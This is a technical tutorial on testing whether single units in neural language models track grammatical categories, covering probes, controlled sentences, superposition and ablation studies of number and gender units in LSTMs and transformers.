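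Because there is no list of correct answers to check a ranking against, *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) proposes scoring each method by how far its top units agree with those of other methods. This helps identify outliers, but methods can agree because they share a weakness. For example, several methods based on probe weights could all select the same suppressor, and a method that correctly left it out would score lower.

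### Encoded and used information

Antverg and Belinkov's second objection applies to every result in this section. A probe finds information that the activations encode, and the model may not use that information when it predicts words. To compare the rankings on use, they altered the top units inside the model. For a change from singular to plural, each chosen unit moved by a step

new activation = old activation + α × (plural average − singular average)

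where the factor α was largest for the unit at the top of the list. They counted a success when the model predicted another form of the same word with the category changed, such as a plural in place of the singular. The table gives the share of predictions that were successes, and the number of altered units, at the point where altering more units stopped helping much.

| Category and layer | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
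|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50 units) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| English number, layer 12 | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |

The probeless ranking had usually done worse than the other two when they were compared using a probe, but here it did best in most cases, often with fewer units. The Gaussian ranking, which chose the best small sets of units for a probe, generally did worst.

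Part of the probeless ranking's advantage may come from the design of the test. The ranking puts the units with the largest difference in averages first, and the test moves each unit by an amount proportional to that difference, so the top units also receive the largest changes. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as the probeless one. The choice of intervention matters even more than the choice of ranking. Setting the top 50 probeless units for Spanish gender to zero, instead of moving them towards the other gender, changed only 1% of the predictions, and none in the intended way.

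## Testing the unit on controlled sentences

In ordinary English text, a unit that tracks a final *s*, like the invented unit A, will also seem to track number, and more text of the same kind won't change that. Nouns such as "children" and "bus" can be used to distinguish a final *s* from number, but they are comparatively rare in a corpus, so it is easier to write sentences that contain them.

### A plural unit that follows the letter s

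Suppose a character model has a unit whose activation histogram separates plural from singular nouns, and someone has named it the plural unit. The table gives its average activation at the end of "dogs" (0.8) and four other words. The numbers are invented.

| Word | Number | Ends in s | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | plural | yes | 0.8 |
| children | plural | no | 0.1 |
| bus | singular | yes | 0.7 |
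| dog | singular | no | 0.1 |
| runs | singular (verb) | yes | 0.7 |

Among nouns that end in *s*, the unit's activation is only 0.1 higher for plurals than for singulars, and among other nouns it does not differ, so the average effect of number is 0.05. A final *s* raises activation by 0.7 in plural nouns and 0.6 in singular nouns, an average of 0.65. Activation is also high on the verb "runs", which confirms that the unit follows the letter, because the *s* on a verb goes with a singular subject and a unit that tracked plurals should have low activation there.

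A histogram of activations on corpus text would still separate most singular nouns from most plural ones. Suppose a sample of text has 300 plural nouns, of which 285 end in *s*, and 700 singular nouns, of which 28 do. If activations stay close to the averages in the table, a cut-off at 0.4 misclassifies only the 15 irregular plurals and the 28 singulars in *s*, so it gets 95.7% of the nouns right. On a set with equal numbers of nouns like "dogs", "children", "bus" and "dog", the same cut-off does no better than chance, classifying half of them correctly.

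### Building the sentences

The table crosses number with the final letter, so each can vary while the other stays fixed. Four nouns are too few for a real test, because "children" also differs from "dogs" in length, frequency and meaning. If the unit's average for each word varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two groups of 25 words has a standard error of about 0.06. A difference of 0.6 would be obvious with groups of that size, but a difference of 0.1 could be due to chance.

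Nouns spelled the same in the singular and plural, such as "sheep", allow closer comparisons. If the unit's activation at the end of "sheep" differs between "this sheep" and "these sheep", the noun's ending can't explain the difference, although the unit could still be carrying over a response to "these".

The examples outside the category matter as much as those inside it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) discusses a supposed politician neuron. If all the examples are people's names, the test can't distinguish a neuron that responds to politicians from one that responds to politics in general. If the contrasting examples are random words, few of them name people, so a neuron that responds to any person would also pass the test.

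For number agreement, Lakretz and colleagues filled fixed sentence patterns with words from small pools, such as 20 nouns and 15 verbs, chosen so that no combination would be odd. In the pattern "the boy near the car greets the guy", they varied the number of the first two nouns independently, which gave four conditions of 600 sentences each. The Gulordava model has no access to the letters in a word, so a unit can't track number by detecting a final *s*. The two conditions in which the nouns differ in number test whether the unit follows the most recent noun instead of the subject.

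The table shows how often the intact model preferred the correct verb form.

| Words before the verb | Correct verb form preferred |
|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2% |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% |
| the boys near the car | 92.0% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% |
| the boy near Pat | 99.3% |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9% |

The model scored 93.9% on the sentences that Linzen and colleagues took from Wikipedia, but you can't tell from this average that it had trouble when a name followed a plural subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that singular subjects are harder when another noun comes before the verb because plural verb forms are more common in English and the model may default to them. That can't explain the errors after "the boys near Pat", where the model too often chose the singular. A unit's effect can also be lost in an average over corpus sentences. Ablating one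 of the two main number units clearly reduced accuracy in some controlled conditions but not on the Wikipedia set.

Sometimes a researcher can't vary one factor within a single sentence and has to balance it by sampling. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a given word. Depth tends to grow with the word's position, so a unit that only counts words would also appear to track depth. They generated 300 sentences of each length from 2 to 25 words and sampled evenly from all combinations of positions 7 to 12 and depths 3 to 8. The final set had 4,033 word positions.

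They then examined unit 1150, one of the units with a high weight for depth, on particular sentence patterns. Its cell state rose between the subject and its verb and dropped sharply afterwards. It also stayed high when a relative clause put another verb before the main one. This rules out a unit that simply resets at the next verb, which would show the same pattern in short sentences but would drop at the verb in the relative clause.

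### Following the subject's number through the sentence

A unit may track the subject's number at the subject itself but lose it a few words later. To test for this, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell singular from plural subjects using cell-state activations at the subject noun. They then applied the classifier, without retraining, at each word of new sentences. If it remains accurate at a later word, the activations there still carry the subject's number in the same form.

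The test used only sentences with an attractor, as in "the boy near the cars" and "the boys near the car". It was run separately on the two number units, 776 and 988, and on all the other units together.

The AUC for each of the two number units stayed high throughout. The AUC for the rest of the network was fairly high until the second "the", then fell to zero around the attractor. Lakretz and colleagues also found ten individual units in the second layer whose AUC was above 0.9 at the subject but dropped to zero once the attractor appeared.

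An AUC of zero is much more informative than one of 0.5. Suppose a unit is at 1 after any plural noun and −1 after any singular one. A classifier trained on the unit's activation at the subject learns that 1 means a plural subject. In "the boys near the car", the unit switches to −1 at "car", so the classifier predicts a singular subject. In "the boy near the cars", it predicts a plural one at "cars". The ranking is perfectly reversed, giving an AUC of zero, because the unit still tracks number accurately but now follows the latest noun. If half the sentences had no attractor, the right and wrong rankings would cancel out, giving an AUC of 0.5, and the unit would seem to have lost all number information.

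The remaining units may also keep the subject's number in some other form, which the classifier could not detect because it had learned only the form present at the subject. Retraining it at the second noun would help test this, but the training sentences would need to come from all four conditions, where the number of one noun does not predict the number of the other. In the sentences used here, the attractor's number is always the opposite of the subject's, so a classifier trained only on them could score perfectly by reading the attractor's number and reversing it.

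Even when a unit tracks the category correctly, the model may choose the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues observed, without giving a count, that the two number units almost always encoded the correct number even when the model made this error. They suspect interference from the units that track the number of the most recent noun.

### Adding a word to the end

Controlled tests can also modify existing sentences. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence, the accuracy of their final-state probe fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. About half of these sentences are positive, so the probe would score close to this by labelling everything positive. If it got all the positive sentences right, it got only about 4% of the negative ones right.

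The average-state probe stayed accurate, which makes sense because the nine letters of "Wonderful" make up less than a tenth of the average for a 100-character sentence, while the final state comes immediately after them. A probe using both the final and the average state still dropped from 91.76% to 53.93% accuracy on the same texts, presumably because training had put most of the weight on the final state.

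The final-state probe also did worse on the two other collections of short reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy fell from 87.52% to 57.22% with "Wonderful" and to 59.52% with "Terrible". On customer reviews, it fell from 91.38% to 77.06% with "Wonderful" and to 48.01% with "Terrible".

These probes used all 4,096 units together, so they don't show whether the sentiment unit moved more or less than the others. A direct test would record its activation at the end of each text with and without the added word. It should also include a neutral word of similar length, such as "Wednesday", to measure the effect of adding any word. Positive and negative reviews need separate results, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of review the added word pushed across the cut-off.

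A person might also read "Wonderful" after a hostile review as sarcasm or as a real change of opinion, so the original review's label is a poor standard for judging the sentiment unit. A rise in the unit's activation would be a mistake if the unit is supposed to track the verdict of the whole review, but correct if it is supposed to track the sentiment of the latest words.

### Responding to more than one thing

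A controlled set of sentences can rule out only the alternative explanations it tests. A unit that tracks grammatical number rather than the final *s* might also respond to French text or to dates, and the sentences above would not show this.

Such a unit would be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. It does this by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across units, and letting the directions overlap.

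Two units can hold three concepts in this way. In the following invented network, each concept adds the activations in its row.

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| plural noun | 1 | 0 |
| French text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| date | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect French text, a later part of the network can compute −0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2. The result is about 1 for French text alone and −0.5 for either of the other concepts alone. But if a plural noun occurs in French text, unit 1 has activation 0.5 and unit 2 has 0.87, so the score for French drops to 0.5. If all three concepts occur together, the activations cancel out, as though none were present. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

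Unit 1 is the best single predictor of plural nouns in this network, since unit 2 stays at 0 for them, but unit 1 also changes with French text and with dates. Being the best predictor means only that no other unit did better on the labelled examples. If those examples are all English and contain no dates, unit 1 will appear to respond only to plural nouns.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classifies superposition as one kind of distributed representation, which is any code that spreads concepts over several units. Polysemantic units can also arise when a network has enough units to give each concept its own. For example, a network could store two concepts, a and b, as a + b in one unit and a − b in another. Both units respond to both concepts, but adding or subtracting their activations recovers each concept exactly, without the interference that superposition causes.

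### Lessons from sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues looked for both kinds of unit in seven transformers of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, limits a probe to k neurons and measures how accuracy changes as k falls from 256 to 1. At k = 1, the probe is a threshold classifier. They tested more than 100 categories, including parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of famous people.

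One experiment used 21 compound terms, such as "social security". The contrasting examples paired one of the two words with a different partner, so a neuron that responded only to "social" or only to "security" would fail. Many single neurons in the early layers passed almost perfectly. On a much broader sample of text, however, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. For one neuron that responded to "prime factors", a run over 10 billion words and word pieces found that 16 of the 20 contexts that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

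The controlled examples ruled out the closest alternatives, but the neuron's other triggers were very unlike them. A claim that a unit is monosemantic therefore needs tests on both controlled sentences and broad text, because they check different things. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found that adding the activations of three polysemantic neurons separated the term almost perfectly from every other combination in their sample. Each neuron had different unrelated triggers, so only the shared term activated all three strongly.

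Accuracy may jump between one neuron and several because the category is a union of narrower ones, rather than because of superposition. For example, a network could recognise athletes through several neurons that each respond to the athletes of one sport. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons of this type, but when they checked other words, most turned out to respond to anything about the sport, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

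A neuron's errors can suggest a more accurate name for what it tracks. A neuron that detects nearly every example of a category but also responds to much else is either polysemantic or tracks something broader. One that is usually right when active but misses many examples probably tracks something narrower. One neuron found by searching for verbs responded to most verbs but not to passive ones, so its category isn't one that a grammar book would list.

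A unit can also score well under the wrong label. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but in the raw counts, less than half of its activations were on titles and the rest were on section headings. The score stayed high because the contrasting examples were random words from the papers, and headings were too rare among them to lower it much.

Gurnee and colleagues thought that some neurons in the middle layers were monosemantic, including one for French text, but they considered this extremely hard to prove. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and it isn't clear whether that counts as a second concept. Rare triggers are also easy to miss. If a trigger occurs once in a million words, a random sample of 100,000 words has about a 90% chance of missing it.

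The kind of text matters as much as the amount. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a BERT neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In each of their four collections, between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four. So some relations between a neuron and a word hold generally, but most of those found in one collection do not. Tests of a plural unit should therefore place the test sentences in several settings, for example inside a review, an encyclopedia article and a conversation.

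### Single units or directions

If polysemantic units are common, it may be better to study directions than single units. Much recent work on transformers assumes this and uses sparse autoencoders to find directions. Two papers from 2026 are more favorable to studying single neurons.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, such as "The parent" and "The parents". They looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that could reproduce the model's preference for one verb form, with the other neurons fixed at their averages. About 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the preference, roughly as few as with features from sparse autoencoders. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features partly because those comparisons measured each layer's output, where the neurons' contributions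 are already mixed, while Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing.

They think single neurons do well there because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which encourages concepts to line up with neurons. Radford and colleagues suggested something similar about the gates of an LSTM. But 200 neurons is far more than one plural unit, and belonging to a small set that controls agreement doesn't make a neuron monosemantic.

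*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with transcoder features. A transcoder is a network that imitates one layer of a transformer using many features, few of which are active at once. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as the features, but over a wider range of activations the neurons were clearly more polysemantic.

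Their test on 1,500 two-word phrases shows that a neuron can predict a phrase well without responding most strongly to it. Probes on neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, yet the context that most strongly activated the chosen neuron was the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. Both results are possible because the phrases are rare. At an AUC of 0.988, an average of 1.2% of the contrasting examples score higher than an occurrence of the phrase. If those examples are typical of ordinary text, about 12,000 of every million positions score higher than the phrase.

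When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, most features in one had no close match in the other. Of the features that did match, usually more than half corresponded to single neurons. A feature that appears in only one training run may reflect the transcoder more than the language model, whereas neurons are part of the language model itself.

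In a recurrent network, neither single units nor directions are certain to be the right thing to test. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent unit networks, which are similar to LSTMs but have a single state, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. Networks with 512 or more units stored the symbol at each position in a separate set of directions. Those with 48 or 64 units used the same directions for every position and stored the symbol at each position at a different scale.

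Decimal digits work in a similar way. If a unit stores the digits 7 and 3 as 0.73, a single cut-off can separate values whose first digit is at least 5 from the rest. No single cut-off can do this for the second digit, because it is at least 5 in 0.19 and 0.78 but not in 0.73, which lies between them. A linear probe on this unit would wrongly suggest that the second digit is missing. The task was artificial, though, and these networks were far smaller than most language models, so the result is a reason for caution but not evidence that LSTMs store grammatical number like this.

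In the Gulordava model, studying grammatical number already requires both single-unit tests and probes. Two single units carry the subject's number past an attractor, while the number of the latest noun is spread over at least ten others. The same controlled sentences can compare the two approaches for any category. The researcher computes a probe's weighted sum at each word and compares it with the unit's activation in every condition. If the sum keeps the subject's number after an attractor and the unit doesn't, the category is encoded along the probe's direction, and it would be a mistake to name the unit after it.

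## Removing the unit from the running network

Units 776 and 988 of the Gulordava model keep the subject's number past an attractor, but the model's verb predictions could still rely on other information instead. To find out, a researcher has to change the network while it runs. Ablation does this by fixing one unit at a constant value, usually zero or the unit's mean, while the rest of the network computes as usual. If the model then gets more verbs wrong, the unit's normal activity was contributing to the predictions, either directly or through other units.

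For number agreement, the procedure has five steps.

1. Run the test sentences through the intact model and record its accuracy in each condition.
2. Fix one unit at the chosen value, from the first word of the sentence to the last word before the verb.
3. Run the same sentences again and record the new accuracies.
4. Release the unit and repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other unit.
5. Compare each unit's effect with the effects of the others. For a set of units, compare it with many random sets of the same size.

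Lakretz and colleagues fixed each of the 1,300 units at zero, one at a time. Testing every unit on all 2,400 sentences of a pattern such as "the boy near the car" takes about 3.1 million runs but no training.

The researcher has to hold the unit's value fixed at every word because each unit's hidden state feeds the other units at the next step. If the researcher silences the unit only at the last word before the verb, it may already have passed the subject's number to other units.

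Zero ablation has the same effect whether the researcher fixes the cell state or the hidden state. A cell state of 0 gives a hidden state of o × tanh(0) = 0, and the rest of the network receives only the hidden state. The two methods differ at other values. Fixing the cell state at −1.5, for example, gives a hidden state of −0.91 × o, which still varies with the output gate, so the unit can transmit whatever that gate responds to.

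### Zero or the mean

An LSTM unit's hidden state can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and may rarely be near zero, so zero is not necessarily an "off" position. For example, suppose two units, P and Q, are in separate small networks. Unit P is at −0.9 after every subject, so it carries no information about number. Unit Q is at −0.9 after singular subjects and at 0 after plural ones.

In both networks, the score for "greet" minus the score for "greets" is twice the unit's activation plus a contribution from the other units. When this difference is positive, the network scores "greet" higher. In P's network, the other units contribute 0.8 after singular subjects and 2.8 after plural ones. In Q's network, they contribute 0.9 after either.

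| Unit | Subject | Activation | Total, intact | Total, unit at 0 | Total, unit at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | singular | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| P | plural | −0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Q | singular | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Q | plural | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In both networks, zero ablation makes the model get every singular subject wrong and every plural subject right. P is only a constant that the other units had learned to offset, and fixing it at its mean changes nothing. Fixing Q at its mean of −0.45 leaves the model with no preference after either kind of subject. Someone who saw only the zero-ablation accuracies would call both P and Q singular units.

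The mean also has a drawback, because it depends on the sentences. If 68% of the subjects are singular, as in the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, Q's mean is −0.61 and the total is −0.32 after every subject. The model then gets all the plural subjects wrong instead of the singular ones. In each of these ablations of Q, the model has lost all information about number, and the fixed value determines only which verb form it predicts every time. Averaging the accuracies for singular and plural subjects avoids the problem, since the average is always 50%.

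*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises zero ablation for pushing activations outside their normal range, which can harm a model whatever the unit's role. It argues that this could explain an earlier report of "language network" neurons in large language models, since ablating those neurons may have done damage because they were outliers. The replacement value doesn't always matter, however. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced selected neurons' activations with their values on a different input, and got similar results with zero and with the mean.

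In other cases, the choice of replacement value matters a great deal. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied a set of channels that respond strongly to the start of a text in Mamba, a newer type of recurrent language model. Channels are Mamba's counterpart of units. Setting the gate inputs of these channels to zero raised the model's loss on the first words by 3.76 nats more than doing the same to equally many random channels. That is equivalent to dividing the probability of the correct next word by about 43. When the inputs were set to one instead, the difference was 26.62 nats.

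### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues counted a unit as having an effect in a condition if removing it lowered accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Units 776 and 988 stood out from the rest. The table gives the percentage of correct verb forms in every condition where either unit had such an effect. A dash means a fall of less than ten points.

| Words before the verb | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
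|---|---|---|---|
| the boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
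| Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 had a clear effect only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues named them the plural unit and the singular unit. No other unit's removal consistently brought accuracy down to around chance in the conditions with an attractor.

The damaged model gives the same answer every time it reads the same sentence, so it isn't guessing, even though its accuracy is near 50%. It also gets some sentences like "the boys near the car" right, so it hasn't simply switched to matching the verb to the most recent noun.

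Removing either unit lowered accuracy by less than ten points when the verb came directly after the subject or after one or two adverbs ("the boys most probably"). With three words in between ("openly and deliberately"), removing either one lowered accuracy by about 17 to 20 points, even though there is no attractor. Other units can evidently supply the subject's number across a word or two, but less reliably across three. Distance isn't the only factor, since the model without unit 776 was more accurate on "the boys near the car kindly" than on "the boys near the car".

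On the Wikipedia sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. Lakretz and colleagues don't report this drop separately for singular and plural subjects. If the whole drop came from sentences with plural subjects, and these made up about 32% of the set, accuracy on them fell by about 58 points, more than in any of the controlled conditions. Either the version of the test set they used contains a larger share of plural subjects, or the unit matters even more in natural sentences.

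Removing the singular unit had no comparable effect on the Wikipedia sentences, but it may have had a moderate one. The table gives only a dash, which could stand for an overall fall of just under ten points. Since 68% of the sentences had singular subjects, that could mean a fall of almost 15 points on those sentences.

The recorded activations of units 776 and 988 differ between singular and plural subjects up to the verb, so neither unit is a constant that happens to favour one verb form, like the invented unit P. They are more like Q. A later paper by some of the same researchers calls them "uni-polar" because each specialises in one grammatical number. If the singular unit stays close to zero after plural subjects, zero ablation puts it in its usual state for those subjects and would hardly harm agreement in plural sentences. The clean division of the damage between singular and plural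 sentences is therefore partly due to the choice of zero. Setting the two units to their mean activations instead might have harmed both kinds of sentence.

### The units behind short-distance agreement

Lakretz and colleagues suspected that the model relies on several units for agreement in short sentences. The likely candidates were ten "short-range" units in the second layer, which track the number of the most recent noun and whose weights to the output layer differ clearly between singular and plural verbs. The researchers removed these ten units, first alone and then along with units 776 and 988, and tested the model on the easy sentences. Both removals reduced accuracy significantly more than random removals of the same number of units did (1,000 random removals, p < 0.01 in every easy task).

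The researchers chose the ten units by their activations and output weights, without looking at how much damage removing each one did. This made the ablation an independent test. If they had chosen units for their effect on the same sentences, removing the set would have looked harmful partly through luck. However, the comparison with random sets was easy to pass, because a random set contains many units with weak connections to verbs and few whose weights separate the two verb forms. Random sets from the second layer, matched for the strength of their connections to verbs, would be a stricter control. The paper gives only the significance level for the joint removals, so the size of the damage is unknown.

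Ablating single units had shown almost no effect in short sentences. Without the joint test, someone might have concluded that no identifiable units were responsible for agreement in those sentences.

### Twenty Italian models

Two such units in one trained network could be an accident of its random starting weights. Lakretz and colleagues say in a footnote that they replicated their key findings in English models with other starting weights and settings, but they give no numbers. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) reports the detailed replication, which is in Italian. It uses the Italian model that Gulordava and colleagues released and 19 more trained on the same text. All 20 models have the same design as the English one and differ from one another only in their starting weights.

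The sentences followed the English pattern, as in *Il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce* ("The boy next to the woman knows"). In the released model, unit 815 mattered most. Fixing its value at zero, as before, reduced accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects followed by a singular attractor, but only from 98% to 95% for singular subjects followed by a plural one.

Unit 815 also encodes number differently from the English pair. Its cell state is negative after singular subjects and positive after plural ones, so one unit represents both numbers. In 19 of the 20 models, the most important unit held the subject's number up to the verb in much the same way. In seven of the 19, that unit used positive and negative values like unit 815, and in the other 12 it specialised in the plural.

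Removing one unit did not bring accuracy down to chance in any Italian model. The researchers therefore ranked the units by their individual effects and removed the top one, the top two and so on up to ten. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals (about 0.15% of the network's units), and every model reached chance after fewer than four. Further removals lowered the average to around 10%, so the models chose the singular verb in most of these sentences.

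The number of critical units is therefore small in every model but varies between models. The 20 Italian models support the claim that long-distance number agreement depends on a few units, while "one unit for the plural, one for the singular" describes the released English model. Because the 20 models share their training text and settings, comparing them tests only whether a result depends on the initialisation.

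The same procedure worked for gender, with adjectives in place of verbs: *Il ragazzo accanto alla madre è basso* ("The boy next to the mother is short"). Removing one unit sharply reduced average accuracy. After three removals, accuracy was 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for feminine subjects with a masculine one. In the released model, the most important unit for gender was 1100, not 815, the number unit.

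### Gender units in French

French provides a further test, because a noun's gender is mostly arbitrary and the network has to learn it noun by noun. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022) found that a French LSTM handled gender agreement well across long intervening phrases. The LSTM performed differently on singular and plural nouns, and the paper suggested using ablation to look for any units responsible.

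Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, ran this search on eight models trained on French Wikipedia. Each had 1,300 units, and three used the same word vectors for input and output. The models had to choose between forms such as *bleue* and *bleu* ("blue") after *la robe avec le sac est* ("the dress with the bag is"), where *robe* is feminine and *sac* is masculine. The researchers varied the gender and number of both nouns, put up to 11 words between the noun and its adjective, and repeated the tests with past participles such as *tombée* and *tombé* ("fallen").

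They report between one and five critical units per model but name only one to three for each. Removing one of these units lowered accuracy by over 40% in some sentences with an attractor. In the model they examined most closely, unit 1098 affected gender agreement after both singular and plural nouns, while unit 870 mattered mainly after plural ones. Unit 958, which they describe as a syntax unit, mattered when there was an attractor or a long gap. The critical units affected both adjectives and participles.

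The damage was very uneven. Agreement with feminine nouns suffered far more than agreement with masculine nouns, which stayed largely intact.

### When only one form suffers

Sukumaran and colleagues explain this with an idea that Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes proposed in 2019. A network may treat one form as the default, so that its weights favour the masculine (or the singular) unless something in the text indicates otherwise. It then needs an explicit signal only for the feminine or the plural. Without the unit that carries this signal, the network uses the default and makes errors with feminine or plural nouns.

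The Italian results for number fit this well. In all 20 models, accuracy was higher for singular subjects with a plural attractor than for plural subjects with a singular attractor, however many units the researchers removed. If the attractor were the whole explanation, accuracy should have fallen equally in both cases. Below-chance accuracy for plural subjects is not enough evidence by itself, because the singular attractor also biases the model towards the singular verb.

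The English results are less clear. The English model has a separate singular unit, and accuracy on singular agreement fell to near chance without it, which shouldn't happen if the singular needs no signal. That would fit the plural default that Lakretz and colleagues suggested for English, but other results of theirs point towards a singular default. When both nouns had the same number as the subject, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy by 20.7 points, while removing the singular unit lowered it by less than ten.

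The evidence also conflicts on gender. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues found no default gender in Italian, although one would expect masculine to be the default in both Italian and French. The materials may be part of the reason, since the Italian nouns all refer to people, whose sex usually matches the noun's gender, while the French examples include objects such as dresses and bags.

Sukumaran and colleagues also suggest that masculine gender may be stored redundantly or spread over many units. Intact masculine agreement doesn't show this. Suppose a damaged model chooses the masculine adjective after 95% of masculine nouns and 90% of feminine ones. Its accuracy on masculine nouns is 95%, but it hardly distinguishes the genders. To argue that masculine gender has its own store, one would have to show that the damaged model still chooses the masculine much more often after masculine nouns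 than after feminine ones.

The same comparison can distinguish a loss of information from a shift in preference. A shift towards the singular would lower accuracy on plural subjects and raise it on singular ones, unless accuracy on the singular ones was already at its maximum. In the Italian study, removing unit 815 lowered accuracy on both, so the model lost information about number.

### Units that pass the cut-off by chance

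Both replications used z-scores to decide which units count as critical. A unit's z-score is its effect minus the average effect of all units, divided by the standard deviation of the effects. Sukumaran and colleagues counted a unit as critical when its z-score was below −3.

If the effects were normally distributed, 0.135% of them would fall below −3 even if no unit had a special role. With 1,300 units, that is about 1.8 units per test. The cut-off alone is therefore not convincing evidence when a test finds one to five critical units in a model. A cut-off of −4 would flag a unit by chance in only about one test in 25.

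The real effects are far from normal, since most units have almost no effect and a few have large ones. This makes z-scores hard to interpret. If one unit lowers accuracy by an amount d and the other n − 1 units have no effect at all, the z-score of that unit is

z = −√(n − 1)

For 1,300 units, the score is about −36, whatever d is. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point would get the same score as one whose removal lowers it by 40 points.

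Unit 815 shows how misleading z-scores can be. Removing it caused a loss of three percentage points for singular subjects and 19 for plural ones, but its z-scores were −30.1 and −27.1, which make it look slightly more important for the singular. The small singular loss stood out more because the other units had even less effect on singular subjects than on plural ones. For singular subjects, a fall of 0.3 points would have been enough for a z-score of −3.

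The evidence for the French results goes beyond units passing the cut-off. An effect of 40% is too large to be a chance fluctuation, and the same units recur from test to test. Sukumaran and colleagues tested all 1,300 units on sentences without an attractor, in 32 combinations of two constructions, four kinds of noun and four distances. If the effects were normally distributed, about 56 units should pass the cut-off by chance across these tests, scattered over the network. The plots label only six different units, and most of the labels are for units 870 and 1098. In sentences with attractors, units such as 802 and 1202 pass only in isolated conditions, so chance is a more plausible explanation for them.

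As in a scan of activations, it is safer to select the units on half of the sentences and measure their effects on the other half. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses such a split to study seven large language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, it measures how consistently the same units rank in the top 1% on both halves of the data, and compares this consistency with the damage from removing those units.

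### Units that can replace each other

Removing a unit may not reveal its role if another unit does the same job. Suppose two units both have the value 1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, and each has a weight of 2 in the choice of verb. The table gives the model's accuracy and the probability of the correct verb form, counting only the singular and plural forms.

| Units removed | Score in favour of the correct form | Accuracy | Probability of the correct form |
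|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 100% | 98% |
| one | 2 | 100% | 88% |
| both | 0 | no preference | 50% |

Removing one unit can leave accuracy unchanged because the correct form still has the higher probability. That probability may still fall, so it is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues computed both. In the released Italian model, each measure identified two units for singular subjects and four for plural ones, so accuracy had not missed any other units with a strong effect.

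Graded measures can also reveal units that push the model away from the correct verb form. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds some in a much deeper language model, among neurons that are active after subjects of one number and nearly inactive after the other. Fixing these units at their means, one at a time, widened the gap between the scores of the correct and the wrong form by 2.7% to 7.0%. The average gap was 3.48, so the change is at most about 0.24 and would rarely alter which form scores higher. A test that looks only for falls in accuracy would therefore miss these units.

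Even probabilities can mislead when two units are exact duplicates, because removing one shows only part of their joint effect. Testing all pairs of 1,300 units would mean running the test sentences 844,350 times, once for each pair removed. Removing the top-ranked units cumulatively takes far fewer runs, but the ranking comes from single removals. If either of two units can fully replace the other, removing just one has no effect, so neither will rank near the top. It is better to choose candidates for joint removal by their activations and output weights, as Lakretz and colleagues did with the short-range units.

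The experiments on Mamba show how extensive such replacement can be, although they concern sets of components rather than single units and don't test a grammatical category. In Mamba-2, channels are grouped into heads that share one gate. Jiang and Zhang found a set of heads that respond specifically to the start of a text, and removing them badly damaged predictions there. They then removed a second set, made up of the heads most active at the start of a text. It shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first set, but removing it did at least as much damage.

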